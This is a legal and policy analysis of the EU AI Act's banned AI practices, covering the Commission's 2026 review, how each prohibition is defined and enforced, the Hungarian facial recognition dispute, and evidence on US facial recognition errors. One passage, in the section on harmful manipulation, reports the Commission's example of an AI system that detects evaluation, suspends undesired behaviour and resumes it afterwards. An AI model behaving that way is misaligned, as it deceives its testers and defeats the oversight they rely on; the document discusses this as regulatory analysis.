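Recital 28 is the nearest thing to a general principle in the Act. It says manipulative, exploitative and social control practices should be prohibited because they are particularly harmful and abusive and contradict EU values such as dignity, equality and democracy. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic commentary, takes this to mean practices that nobody can use without risking the EU's fundamental rights and values. That can't be the whole test, because software that sorts job applications also puts fundamental rights at risk, and the Act allows it on conditions. The difference must be whether a practice is "particularly harmful and abusive", which the recital doesn't define.

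*Article 112* of the Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year, using an "objective and participative methodology". The first review was due in August 2025, but the Commission gave priority to its rules for general-purpose models and postponed the review to the autumn (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall*). It published the review on 20 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*).

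In it, the Commission acknowledges that the Act states criteria for adding high-risk uses but not for adding prohibitions, so it inferred the latter from the law's underlying rationale. It will consider a change to Article 5 only if at least two conditions are both met:

1. A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the current prohibitions don't cover it.
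2. Other EU legislation leaves a gap, so that a change to the prohibitions is necessary.

The Commission also says a review may be warranted when there is "substantial evidence" of such a practice and the practice qualifies as especially harmful and abusive. This adds a threshold of seriousness to the first condition, but the Commission again does not define it.

The criteria for high-risk uses, in *Article 7*, are much more detailed. A new use must fall within one of eight areas, such as employment or policing, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven factors, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, how many people it could affect, whether those people can opt out, and how much power the deployer has over them. The Commission says the aim is to take account of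 both the severity and the probability of a possible harm.

| | Adding a prohibition | Adding a high-risk use |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Parliament and Council, by amending the Act | The Commission, under powers the Act gives it |
| Where the criteria come from | The Commission's inference from the Act's rationale | Article 7 |
| Harm | The practice undermines EU values or Charter rights | The risk at least equals that of uses already on the list |
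| Benefits of the use | No mention | A factor |
| Whether people can reverse the outcome | No mention | A factor |
| Other EU law | Must leave a gap | A factor |
| Removal from the list | No criteria | The risk is no longer significant, and protection would not fall |

The Act has looser criteria for prohibitions, its harshest measure, than for the high-risk list. This is probably because the Commission can extend the high-risk list itself, so legislators needed to limit its discretion. Only Parliament and the Council can change the prohibitions, and a legislature doesn't need to give itself criteria. The Commission can only recommend or propose a new ban, which Parliament and the Council can adopt for their own reasons.

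There is also a more principled reason to leave out probability and benefits. The Commission describes the prohibited practices as violating rights "by their inherent nature". On the stronger view of rights, such a violation is certain whenever the practice occurs, and no benefit could justify it. But this reasoning fits only part of the list. The ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely, so it still depends on probability. The ban on live identification has exceptions for finding abducted people and preventing terrorist attacks, so the legislators must have weighed its benefits.

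### The test in use

The Commission gathered evidence by asking the member states in May 2025, holding a public consultation in June and July, and searching a database of AI incidents.

Most of the member states at the meeting saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main argument was that it was too early, because the prohibitions had applied for only three months, the rules on enforcing them would not apply until August 2026, and there was little experience to learn from. This is a stronger reason to postpone judging whether the existing bans work than to decide against adding one, since a practice that the list doesn't cover can do harm however well the existing bans work.

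The consultation drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further prohibitions. This probably understates the demand for new bans, because the consultation was mainly about high-risk systems and the Commission counted everyone who left the question on prohibitions blank as satisfied with the list. The respondents included 150 companies, 93 associations and 56 civil society organisations, so they were not a sample of the public. The figure is best read as showing that at least 55 or so respondents had a specific ban in mind.

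The Commission drew its incidents mainly from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mostly the news media. The monitor contained 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other laws that the Commission thought sufficient, such as those on privacy and copyright. About a tenth involved regulated products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles. The Commission set aside others because transparency rules would deal with them or because the risk was only hypothetical. It examined the remaining 30% or so, roughly 1,100 incidents, more closely. About two thirds of these were relevant to the prohibitions, and the rest to the high-risk list.

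The Commission gave rough proportions instead of exact counts because many of the database's summaries were too short for it to classify an incident with confidence. News reports are also more likely to cover visible harms, such as fake nude images, than harms the victim may never discover, such as a migrant's application failing because software misread her face. The Commission also excluded hypothetical risks, which left out cases where waiting for the first incident would be a mistake because the harm is irreversible. This matters little for most of the practices it considered, but it would matter for a use whose first serious incident could be a disaster.

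The Commission examined five proposals or concerns in some detail and found a clear gap in only one.

Several respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration, where the Act treats it as high-risk. Such a ban would have restored part of what Parliament voted for in 2023. The Commission saw no immediate need for it because it had no empirical evidence that the high-risk requirements were insufficient to protect fundamental rights, but it marked the area for further consideration.

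Nobody could have had evidence that the safeguards had failed, because the high-risk requirements had not yet taken effect. The 2026 amendment has since postponed them to December 2027. Supporters of a ban therefore faced a standard they could not meet, while those who preferred safeguards did not have to show that these would work. Legislators had not applied this standard to the original prohibitions. They banned emotion recognition in workplaces without first regulating it as a high-risk use. The Commission could reply that a ban is a severe step and that it makes sense to try milder rules first. But until the requirements apply, someone whom a border system misjudges has only whatever protection other laws give.

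One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure or compromise databases. Existing law seemed sufficient to the Commission, which cited the EU's cybersecurity legislation and its directive on attacks against information systems, but kept the issue under observation. The Commission's view is plausible for purpose-built tools, since the directive already requires member states to criminalise the intentional sale of programs designed primarily for such attacks.

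Respondents also raised interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make ("dark patterns") and designs that make a product addictive. The Commission says the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation already cover the worst cases, and that consumer law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may cover others. It will monitor whether that is enough. It gave a similar answer on AI companions and therapy chatbots.

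**Scams.** AI systems intended for fraud, such as a tool that imitates a relative's voice to ask for money, may also fall under the existing bans, but only if the financial harm is significant and there is a plausible causal link between the harm and the AI. The Commission wants to see how member states interpret "significant" before it decides whether the bans leave a gap.

The Commission considered whether the bans on manipulation and exploitation could cover AI tools that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. It concluded that they could not, because the tools don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. For example, a woman whose classmate makes a fake nude picture of her has not been deceived into doing anything. This was the only case where the Commission identified a potential regulatory gap.

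The Commission more briefly dismissed bans on AI in migration management, on voice clones in consumer products and on AI-generated personas in political messages, saying they did not appear to meet the threshold at the current stage of AI development. It did not explain how each fell short, so it is hard to tell whether it considered the practices too mild, too rare or too well covered by other laws.

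These decisions suggest that the second condition usually decided the outcome. The Commission rarely denied that a practice was harmful, but it usually found that some other provision might apply, and it counted the Act's own high-risk and transparency rules among these. In effect, it was asking whether milder measures would be enough. This is a sensible question, but the answer depends on compliance and enforcement, which nobody could yet observe for most of the Act in 2025.

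### Criteria and politics

Legislators acted on sexual deepfakes before the first review of the AI Act's bans came out. The Commission had told a member of Parliament in a letter that the existing prohibitions didn't cover them, according to *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). By March 2026, parliamentarians and governments were already pressing for an explicit ban in talks on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. They reached a deal on 7 May, which the Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The review, published thirteen days later, still described the gap as needing further analysis, and a footnote described the Omnibus as still under negotiation.

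Most of the governments that agreed to the ban in May 2026 had seen no need for changes a year earlier. The two positions may be consistent, since the governments had said that the evidence was thin and that they would look again. But they had expected to learn from enforcing the existing prohibitions, and enforcement had not begun when they agreed to the new one, so something else must have changed their minds.

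The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that the criteria have no effect and the EU bans whatever causes enough outrage. Legislators banned the one practice for which the Commission found a gap, and the Commission had stated its view before the deal. Its legal analysis probably helped, because nobody could argue that the existing prohibitions were enough. But the review was not an independent prediction, since the Commission finished it during the negotiations.

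Politics seems to have had more influence on the review's starting point. The 2024 list was a compromise between Parliament and the governments, and the Commission then required substantial evidence from anyone who wanted to change it. Parliament failed to secure a ban on emotion recognition at borders in the 2023 negotiations. If it had succeeded, the same lack of evidence would presumably have kept the ban in place, since most respondents did not ask the Commission to remove any prohibition and the Act has no criteria for removing one. Written criteria would not have prevented the compromise, but they would have made it easier to see which exemptions the stated reasons don't justify.

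### Two international formulas

Two international texts from 2024 also address when to ban a use of AI, but neither lists prohibited uses. The first is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. Under Article 16(4), each party must assess the need for a "moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

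This obliges states to consider a ban but not to adopt one. Each state decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, and may then choose a milder measure. The formula improves on the EU's test in one respect, by explicitly mentioning a moratorium. For emotion recognition at borders, the Commission considered only a ban or continued high-risk status. A moratorium until the high-risk rules apply would have covered the years in which migrants are protected by neither a ban nor those rules.

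The second text is a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. It calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law", or that pose undue risks to human rights. It isn't binding, but its first criterion is more precise than "contrary to EU values", because it depends on whether there is any lawful way to operate the system. If there is, the criterion supports conditions instead of a ban. Police could argue that live facial recognition can be used lawfully, for example briefly and under a judge's order to find a kidnapped child. The second criterion is much looser, because deciding which risks are "undue" requires the same weighing of harms, benefits and safeguards as before.

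The two UN criteria would also change the argument about emotion recognition at borders. Under human rights law, a state that interferes with someone's privacy must normally show that the measure is suited to a legitimate aim. If software can't reliably tell from a face whether a traveller is lying, human oversight can't make it suitable for that purpose, and lawmakers don't need to wait for the high-risk rules to fail before banning it. The dispute would then be about whether the software works, which researchers can test now.

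## How the EU's prohibited practices are defined and enforced

Article 5 of the AI Act bans a practice only if it meets every condition in one of the prohibitions. For example, it does not ban manipulative systems if the harm is minor, or emotion-recognition software used only outside work and education. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the first eight prohibitions took effect, explain in about 135 pages how the Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, but national authorities and companies have little other guidance so far.

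### Harmful manipulation

The ban on harmful manipulation has the most elaborate set of conditions. It applies to anyone who markets, supplies or uses an AI system, provided that:

1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. the techniques materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided;
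3. the decision causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link running from the technique through the decision to the harm.

One of the European Commission's examples is a chatbot that a company offers to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits the weaknesses of particular users and pushes them to exercise without resting or drinking water. The ban applies if some of them can reasonably be expected to follow this advice, when they otherwise would not have, and to have a heart attack or another serious health problem. It applies even if the company wanted its users to be healthy.

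The Act does not define the three kinds of technique, so the Commission had to define them. A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, like an image shown too briefly to notice. A manipulative technique typically exploits a bias or psychological weakness, and people may be unable to resist it even when they know about it. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to get money. None of this requires human intent, because a model can learn to manipulate from its training data or from people who reward manipulative answers when rating them during training.

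The Commission's examples of deception include a system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission says this may be prohibited if significant harm is reasonably likely. The example is surprising because the system deceives its testers rather than its users. To show that the second condition is met, an authority would probably have to argue that the testers, or the managers who relied on them, made a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as releasing the system.

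The Commission borrows its test for the second condition from consumer law. An authority normally asks how the technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches, and does not have to prove that the technique changed anyone's behaviour. If a system tailors its messages to each person, the average member may not be a useful guide, and the authority can consider a particular individual instead.

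The third condition excludes many cases. The Act doesn't define "significant harm" either, but the European Commission says it can be physical, psychological or financial, and that relevant factors include its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't qualify, but they may if the victims are children. Psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure, so the Commission leaves its severity to case-by-case judgment.

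The causal link requirement excludes harm that comes from outside the system. For example, a provider is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider knows nothing about.

The Commission says that accidental falsehoods from a generative system may not count as prohibited deception if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in suitable safeguards, and if nobody intends or uses the system for sensitive purposes such as health, education or elections. "Merely incidental" manipulative behaviour also falls outside the ban as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

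This makes the manipulation ban less absolute than it looks, because whether it applies depends partly on a company's safeguards. The maker of the health chatbot might have stayed within the law by testing the product properly and correcting its advice. For companies that don't set out to manipulate anyone, Article 5(1)(a) seems to work much like a duty to take reasonable care, backed by a very large fine.

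### The narrower conditions in five other bans

The ban on exploiting vulnerability also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an authority need not identify a manipulative technique if it can show that the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This closed list narrows the ban more than any other condition. A game that pressures children into dangerous stunts could fall under the ban, but one that targets adults who are lonely after a divorce would probably have to meet the conditions for manipulation to be prohibited. Systems that fall outside the ban are not automatically high-risk. Software that assesses people for health or life insurance is on the high-risk list, for instance, but most chatbots and games are not.

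Social scoring means evaluating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The narrowest condition of the ban is that the score must lead to bad treatment that either rests on data from an unrelated part of life or is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A council that cut a family's housing allowance because the parents argued with their neighbours online would probably break the rule. A bank that scores borrowers on how they repaid earlier loans normally would not. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, along with systems that decide who is entitled to public benefits. The final text covers private companies as well as public authorities, as the data protection authorities had requested in 2021.

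The ban on scraping faces applies to AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by collecting images from the internet or security cameras. The collection must be untargeted, so the ban covers someone who gathers every face on a social network but not a police officer who looks for pictures of one named suspect. The database must also be meant for facial recognition, so a company that collects faces to train an image generator falls outside this ban, though data protection law still applies to it. A system that identifies people remotely from a lawfully built database is classified as high-risk.

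The ban on emotion recognition is narrow mainly because it covers only workplaces and education. A call centre may not use software to infer its employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but it may use the software on its customers. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is classed as high-risk. The ban still applies to an employer that uses a general product whose terms forbid inferring employees' emotions, because the European Commission reads "use" to include any misuse.

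Biometric categorisation uses people's bodies or faces to sort them into groups. The Act bans it only when it is used to infer an individual's race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits age, sex and disability, although the data protection authorities wanted gender included. The Act generally classes systems that infer other sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk. The ban also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, so a developer could check, for example, whether a set of training photographs contains enough dark-skinned people.

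### Live identification by police

The eighth of the original prohibitions covers the use of live remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. These spaces include privately owned places that anyone can enter, such as shops and stadiums, even if visitors need a ticket, but not prisons or border controls. Unlike the other prohibitions, this one does not ban companies from marketing the systems it describes. A firm may therefore sell a live system to the police, who may use it only within the exceptions.

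The exceptions fall into three groups. Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary to:

- search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locate or identify a person suspected of an offence listed in an annex to the Act, if the maximum sentence for it in that country is at least four years in prison.

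The annex includes terrorism, murder and rape, but also drug trafficking and environmental crime. A large city will have people suspected of these offences almost every day, as the data protection authorities had warned. The Act addresses this concern mainly through procedural requirements.

Suppose police want to scan faces at a railway station to find a kidnapped child. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. The court or authority may agree only if objective evidence shows that the search is necessary and proportionate, and it must limit when and where the police search and whom they look for. In an urgent case, the police can start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours, the same deadline Montana sets for its warrants.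 If authorisation is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

Police must also notify the national AI regulator and the national data protection regulator of each use. Police may not rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on anyone.

Police can use these exceptions only if a national law permits it, so the ban is total in any member state that passes no such law. A state may permit live identification for all, some or none of the listed purposes, and it can make stricter rules than the Act does. This design is useful because the ban stays in place when legislators can't agree. According to the European Commission, the EU treaties let Ireland decide not to apply the rules on live identification, and let Denmark decide not to apply fully the prohibitions on police use that rest on the EU's powers over data protection.

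Police have much more freedom when they search recorded footage, because Article 5 does not cover retrospective identification. The Act's rules on it, including the 48-hour deadline for seeking authorisation, are part of the high-risk requirements, which do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a police force that films a crowd and searches the footage the next day must comply with data protection law and any national rules, but the Act adds almost no further requirements.

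### The dispute over Hungary

A Hungarian law soon tested the difference between live and retrospective searches. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament allowed the authorities to ban public events, such as Pride marches, that depict or promote homosexuality or gender change to people under 18. According to eucrim's *Hungary*, anyone who attends a banned event risks a fine of up to €500, and the authorities may use facial recognition on anyone suspected of a petty offence. Most petty offences are unrelated to protest, so this power applies well beyond Pride.

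If police used this power for live identification, they would almost certainly break Article 5. Attending a banned march is not one of the offences listed in the annex, and its penalty is a €500 fine, far below the Act's threshold of four years in prison. Tamás Lattmann, a Hungarian expert on EU law, argued that the Act forbids using the technology for anything except the crimes it lists (Euronews, 2025). Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* quotes Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, as saying that the Hungarian law "appears to enable" live surveillance of Pride events.

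The Commission was more cautious. A spokesperson said that legality under the Act would depend on whether police used the software live or after the event. This is a correct reading of Article 5, but the distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to go to a banned march. They are worried about being fined, whether the police identify them within seconds or the following week.

The Act defines "law enforcement" in terms of criminal offences and threats to public security, so a government could argue that identifying people who commit petty offences is not law enforcement. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* replies that calling attendance an "infraction" does not exempt Hungary from EU law. EDRi seems to have the better argument, since otherwise any state could avoid the ban by reclassifying an offence. However, the European Commission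 does distinguish between criminal and administrative offences elsewhere in Article 5, where it puts predictions of administrative offences outside the ban on crime prediction.

In September 2025, shortly before a Pride march in the city of Pécs, three civil liberties groups called on the Commission to start infringement proceedings against Hungary. They argued that the law permits live identification and therefore directly breaches Article 5, according to ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025). The Commission did not commit to starting proceedings. Before the Budapest march of June 2026, it was still assessing a reply from the Hungarian authorities, the website TrueQueer reported.

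By then Hungarian politics had changed. Police had banned Budapest Pride in 2025, but 350,000 to 400,000 people marched anyway, by the organisers' estimate. In April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that a clause in Hungary's child protection law, on which the ban on such assemblies relied, breached EU law. A new government under Péter Magyar took office in May, and the police let the 2026 march go ahead. A lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union suspected the change of government was the reason, according to Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026).

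The facial recognition power was still in force that June. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől* (2026) reported that six organisations had asked the government and parliament to restore the earlier version of the facial recognition law, and then to consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology. On 13 October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to soften the child protection law. Human rights campaigners welcomed the reform but saw important gaps in it, according to Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026). The reform does not by itself remove the power to use facial recognition, which comes from a different statute.

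So far the marchers seem to have gained more from an election and a judgment about another law than from Article 5. If the Commission had gone to court over the AI Act, judges might have had to decide how long police must wait before a search no longer counts as live. That question remains open for every other member state.

### Are the bans too vague or too narrow?

The criticism that the prohibitions are vague best fits the ban on manipulation. "Appreciably impair", "purposefully manipulative" and "significant harm" are standards in Kaplow's sense. The European Commission's guidelines reduce the uncertainty with examples, but they repeatedly leave the answer to a case-by-case assessment. A company with an addictive companion app can read all of the guidelines and still not know whether its product is legal. Enforcement is also difficult, because an authority must link a technique to a decision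 and that decision to a significant harm, often using evidence that only the company holds.

The complaint about narrowness applies more to the biometric bans. They leave out emotion recognition at borders, retrospective searches of crowds, and software that sorts faces by age or sex. The Commission also tells authorities to interpret all the prohibitions narrowly, because breaches bring the highest fines and interfere most with other people's freedoms. The fines are a reasonable ground for caution, since people should be able to tell what conduct will be punished. The second reason is odd, because severe interference with people's freedoms would normally be a reason to read a ban broadly.

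Defenders can reply that narrow drafting makes a flat ban proportionate. When no safeguard can make a banned use lawful, the legislature has to exclude worthwhile uses from the ban in advance. The Commission mentions an autistic person who uses emotion recognition in private life. A general ban on the technology would prevent that use, presumably to protect employees whom a ban on workplace use protects just as well.

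This reply is convincing for emotion recognition at work. An inspector can establish that a building is an office, and a trade union can find out whether the employer has bought the software. The reply helps much less with manipulation, where the conditions are narrow but unclear, and someone has to judge what went on in a user's mind, which an inspection can't establish. The ban on workplace emotion recognition therefore does well on the fifth of the six tests, whether the legislature can define the use narrowly, while the ban on manipulation does badly.

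The reply also depends on milder rules covering whatever the bans leave out. For the biometric practices, those rules are mostly the high-risk requirements, which do not apply yet, so narrow bans on these practices are harder to defend for now.

### Who can enforce the bans, and against whom

A company that breaks one of the prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in sales risks a fine of up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the Act applies the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with sales of €2 million faces at most €140,000. That may not deter someone who sells a prohibited tool and expects to close the company if caught. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the same maximum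 fines apply to the ban on sexual deepfake tools, in force since 2 December 2026.

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are lawful, do most of the enforcement. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint. Anyone with grounds to think there has been a breach may complain, even if they are not a victim, which matters because victims rarely notice practices such as covert manipulation. When a case crosses borders, the national authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission can decide whether the system is a prohibited practice. This should prevent the same product from being legal in one country and banned in another.

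Public bodies may face smaller fines or none, because each member state decides whether, and how far, its own authorities can be fined. For live identification, the state passes the law that permits the use, its courts or agencies authorise each search, its regulators supervise the police, and it can exempt the police from fines. If all these controls fail, the main remedy is for the Commission to take the state to court, and the Hungarian case suggests that the Commission is slow to do so.

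It can be hard to say who is responsible when a general-purpose system is put to a prohibited use. The European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against prohibited uses that they can reasonably foresee, and to exclude those uses in their contracts. But the provider of a model that can read emotions may not know whether a customer is using it in an office or a clinic. The provider must act if it learns of a prohibited use, for instance from a report, but the Commission does not want it to monitor its customers generally. Publishing a system under an open-source licence does not exempt it from Article 5.

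The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on purpose, so a private contractor that runs live facial recognition to gather information for an intelligence agency is exempt, while police who use the same system to catch thieves are not. A product sold for both exempt and non-exempt purposes has to comply. The Court of Justice has defined national security as covering threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism, and has held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But intelligence agencies do much of their work in secret, so an outsider would find it hard to show that a system had also been used for ordinary policing.

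The prohibitions became binding in February 2025, but the Act's rules on fines for breaching them applied only from August 2025, and its rules on market surveillance only from 2 August 2026. For the first six months, someone harmed by a prohibited practice could in principle go to a national court, but no regulator could impose a fine under the Act. After that, enforcement depended on the country. Finland's authorities, for example, had powers under the Act from January 2026, but many member states were slow to prepare. They should have named their authorities and a single point of contact by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list showed contact points for only eight of the 27 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Some of the others may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities.

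No fine or investigation under Article 5 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission has concentrated on general-purpose models, and gained the power to investigate their providers on 2 August 2026. On 1 September, it sent more than 30 companies questions about safety, security and copyright (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The "first enforcement test" that Euronews reported in October concerned incidents at AI laboratories (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The procedure for the Commission's own fines was still a draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

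Four months of full enforcement is too short a time to conclude that the bans have failed. Investigations usually take longer than that, and some companies may have withdrawn products or never launched them, which a list of fines would not show. But fines would also be absent if employers were quietly using AI to read their workers' emotions and nobody had complained. Surveys of employers, or inspections of what they have bought, could show whether this is happening. Meanwhile, the Commission has used other laws where it wanted to move quickly, and in January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the risks of generative AI under the EU's existing digital rules, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

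## Facial recognition bans in the United States

American cities began to ban facial recognition in 2019, and most of their bans apply only to police and other public bodies. Supporters argue mainly that the software's mistakes lead police to arrest innocent people, and that easy identification ends anonymity in public, a harm that would remain even if the software never made a mistake.

### Errors and wrongful arrests

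The best-known evidence on errors comes from tests published in December 2019 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs from government databases. False positives, in which the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people, were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

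That range comes from one-to-one verification, though people often quote it as if it described police searches. In one-to-many searches, the kind police run, NIST found more false positives for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

The software has improved a lot since then. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, errors in a standard search of 1.6 million mugshots fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. The best system missed a person in the database about once in 2,000 searches, at a setting that produced a false match about once in 300.

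But large differences between groups remain. The Federation calculates from NIST's March 2025 data that the ten best systems produced on average 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the laboratory measures false positives by comparing good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's cutoff, the similarity score above which two portraits count as a match, to allow three false positives per 100,000 comparisons overall.

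These ratios are uncertain, partly because photographs from different countries may differ in camera, lighting and labelling as well as in the people they show. The chief scientist of a leading company told the Federation that the racial difference in practice is a factor of about 1.5. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 23 for the top ten. It is safer to conclude that the gap depends heavily on the product than that it has closed.

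A ratio is also a poor measure of how many people a system harms. If errors become half as common for everyone, the ratio stays the same, but each thousand searches harms fewer people. But police may run more searches as the software improves, so total errors could still rise.

Even a small error rate can produce many false matches when police search a large database. If they compared one photograph with 1.6 million mugshots at NIST's cutoff, which allows three false matches per 100,000 comparisons, they could expect about 48 false matches. For such a search, they need a much stricter cutoff or someone to check the results.

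In *Face Recognition*, slides from a talk, Grother (2026), the main author of the 2019 study, shows why many police searches don't use a strict cutoff. In "investigation" mode, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, say eight, whatever their scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight are innocent. A better algorithm can't prevent this, because it still has to return eight people. Even where the software applies a cutoff, an operator may be able to lower it. In Grother's example, modelled on the software of Clearview AI, a company that supplies many American police forces, a search at a cutoff of 45 returns nothing. The operator then tries 42 and gets two "leads".

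Accuracy also depends on the quality of the photograph. Grother says that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed "100% of the time" if the right person is in the database, the stored picture isn't too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is good enough. Security camera images often aren't good enough, because the cameras film people from above, at a distance or in poor light. Poor images can produce false matches as well as missed ones. In one of Grother's examples, a face only 32 pixels by 24 gets a high score against the wrong person.

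The usual safeguard is for an officer to check the candidates. But Grother's slides show that leading algorithms are much better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, rushed or untrained. The candidates are also the faces in the database that look most like the suspect, so the officer gets the hardest comparisons. People can still help by ruling out a candidate because of a small feature, and by looking for other evidence, such as where the candidate was at the time.

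In many of the known wrongful arrests, police failed to look for such evidence. By June 2026, American police had wrongly arrested at least 15 people after a false match, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Robert Dillon, the man in the title, was arrested over an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. An employee had told police that the suspect was a regular customer, and a search of licence-plate records found no sign of Dillon's car nearby. Police didn't tell the court any of this when they applied for the warrant.

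Biometric Update reports that the software gave Dillon a similarity score of 93%. The Federation points out that such scores may not correspond to the probability that a match is right, but an officer could easily take this one to mean a 93% chance that Dillon was guilty.

Police also had a witness who picked Dillon's photograph out of a lineup. This was not independent confirmation, because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the suspect and the other photographs showed people who looked less like the suspect. Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. In another Jacksonville case, the sheriff's office objected to the phrase "police AI misidentification", saying that the victim had picked the man out of a lineup, according to Common Dreams. If the software had suggested him for the lineup, the victim's choice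 was not independent confirmation either.

Fifteen arrests is a small number for a technology that a tenth of American police departments use. The New York police alone made 2,878 arrests after facial recognition searches in their first five years of using it, according to the Federation. But 15 is a minimum, since a suspect may never learn that police used the software. Yu and Wessler describe how Maryland police obtained warrants for Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail after her arrest in 2021, and the ACLU publicised the case only in 2026. Most of the people in the known cases are Black, although Dillon and several others are white.

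These cases support strict safeguards at least as well as they support a ban. Detroit's police made three of the known wrongful arrests, in 2019, 2020 and 2023. The city's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams stops them from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup, and Indiana has a similar rule in state law. Detroit's facial recognition searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Yu and Wessler list no wrongful arrest there after the settlement. The numbers are too small to prove that the rule works, but the rule addresses the failure that led to about half of the known cases.

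The best argument for a ban here is that police ignored earlier safeguards. Many departments already told officers that a match was not enough to justify an arrest, but officers made arrests on little more than a match anyway. That instruction would have prevented much of the harm if more officers had followed it. Detroit's rule is easier to enforce because it governs what officers may put in a warrant application, which someone outside the investigation can check.

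### The end of anonymity in public

People on the street may see a woman leave an immigration lawyer's office, but few will know who she is. The police could always have found out by sending an officer to follow her, but they had too few officers to do this for everyone who visited the office in a year. Facial recognition removes that limit because, once the cameras and the database exist, identifying one more person takes almost no extra work.

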